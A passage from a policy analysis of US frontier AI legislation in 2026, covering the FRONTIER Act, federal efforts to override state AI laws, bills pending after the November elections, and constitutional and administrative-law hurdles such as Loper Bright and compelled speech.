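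A voluntary review may be partly compulsory in practice. ARI writes that the administration regularly prevents frontier releases on criteria it has not specified. If so, developers already face something like a licensing system, but without published standards or a way to appeal, and they might benefit from a law. Under the FRONTIER Act, any federal official could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through the act's emergency orders, each of which would need written reasons and an end date.

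The accord does not solve the collective action problem that Anthropic cited when it dropped its pause pledge. The accord also does not specify how strict the controls must be or what an auditor should test.

#### Overriding state laws without Congress

The administration has also tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing these laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. The order also cut off some federal broadband money for states whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous". In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal regulation and are therefore void.

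The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replies that neither the president nor the Commission can cancel state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes how its director, Alan Butler, has made this argument at each step. His argument about the president is well supported, because an executive order directs federal officials, and only the Constitution, a federal statute, a treaty or a regulation authorised by statute can override state law. The task force can still ask judges to strike laws down, and a state may back down before they rule. Colorado replaced its AI Act while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over it.

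Political pressure can work even earlier, before a bill becomes law. Utah's HB 286 would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. In February 2026, the White House told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, then defeated a sitting state senator in a primary.

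### Prospects after the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) gives them at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They will need at least four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes usually needed to advance a bill. If Trump vetoes the bill, they will need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override the veto.

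The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then must start again. In mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The main proposals on frontier models stood as follows in early December:

| Proposal | Position |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Referred to two House committees in July. Trahan has outlined a new version but not published its text |
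| AI Kill Switch Act | In the Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants a vote before the Congress ends |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in both houses in September. It would pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists |
| SAFE AI Act | Part of Senator Mark Warner's July policy framework. NIST would lead a process for testing and verifying models |
| OpenAI's and ARI's plans | Proposals to legislators, not bills |

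The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The rewritten bill may lose that support. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. The new version would also expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors.

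The floor attracts Democrats but removes much of what the bill offered industry, so the rewritten bill is more likely to win a House majority, but the president is less likely to sign it. Lieu, who will join the Democratic leadership in January, has said he would reject a ceiling, and he is drafting his own bill on testing and auditing. States may act before Congress does. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and gain full control of six more states.

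### Legal obstacles to an agency's rules

Even with a clear statute, the agency would face several legal hurdles. The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to use notice and comment, the normal procedure for federal regulations. The agency publishes a proposal, invites the public to respond, answers significant objections and publishes a final rule with its reasons. A company can then ask a court to strike the rule down as arbitrary.

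The bill allows 180 days for this. The Defense Department proposed its main CMMC rule in December 2023 and took almost ten months to publish the final version, even though NIST had written the underlying standard years before. An Under Secretary with a new office and no agreed tests would probably miss the deadline or issue something very general. But the same procedure makes a finished rule harder to weaken. The White House could tell NIST to delete passages from a voluntary framework, but an agency that wanted to weaken a binding threshold would have to propose the change, hear objections and defend its reasons in court.

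#### Delegation to officials and to private bodies

Congress may let an agency make rules if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide them. This test is easy to pass, and the Supreme Court has struck down federal laws for failing it only in 1935. An instruction to keep catastrophic risk below a model's benefits would very likely be enough. Courts are more likely to strike down rules that an agency makes without a new statute. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022, the Supreme Court has expected clear permission from Congress before an agency settles a question of great economic and political importance. NIST therefore could not start licensing frontier models under its general duty to develop standards.

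Private verifiers raise a different problem, because the Constitution limits how much government power private bodies can hold. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Court rejected a law that let the largest coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors. Private bodies may assist an agency if the agency keeps control. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court upheld a telephone subsidy scheme in which a private company calculates the budget, because the federal regulator makes the final decision.

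A dispute over horse racing suggests how much control the government may need to keep over rules written by private bodies. A 2020 law let a private authority write national safety rules for racing, and a federal appeals court ruled against the law because the Federal Trade Commission could not change those rules. Congress then gave the Commission that power. The FRONTIER Act looks fairly safe by comparison, since the Under Secretary licenses the verifiers, sets minimum requirements for their assessments and can revoke their licences. A law that required developers to obey whatever threshold an industry body chose would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge.

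#### Loper Bright

Until 2024, courts usually accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, holding that judges must decide for themselves what a law means. The law in that case clearly allowed the agency to require government-approved observers on herring boats, but it was unclear whether herring boat owners had to pay for them.

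The parallel with outside evaluators at an AI company is close. The FRONTIER Act avoids the same gap for evaluators by requiring the developer to hire the verifier, but it doesn't avoid it for thresholds. If Commerce set a minimum threshold and a developer sued, a judge would decide whether "minimum requirements" include thresholds, and Commerce's opinion would count only as far as it was persuasive. Congress can still give an agency discretion that courts must respect, but only in words that a judge will recognise as granting it.

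#### The First Amendment

Developers could also argue that some duties violate their freedom of speech. The government can generally require companies to publish plain facts about their products, but it has more difficulty making them publish opinions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled matters such as hate speech and extremism.

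In a safety framework, a test score or an incident date is a fact, while an explanation of why the remaining risk is acceptable is closer to an opinion. Officials could reduce the compelled-speech problem by having the company publish only the facts and send its risk judgements to the regulator in confidence, although the public would then learn less. The government also has a stronger reason to require disclosure for frontier safety than it had for content moderation, since the aim is to prevent mass deaths rather than influence what people may say online.

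An order against publishing a model's weights would raise the harder question of whether weights are protected speech. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that stopped him from publishing encryption code. An appeals court ruled in 1999 that the rules were an unlawful restraint on speech. It then withdrew that ruling so it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the court ruled again. A developer would argue that weights are like code. The government could reply that people read source code to learn from it, whereas almost nobody can read a file of billions of numbers, and that the order concerns what the file can do. No court has decided which argument is right for a frontier model.
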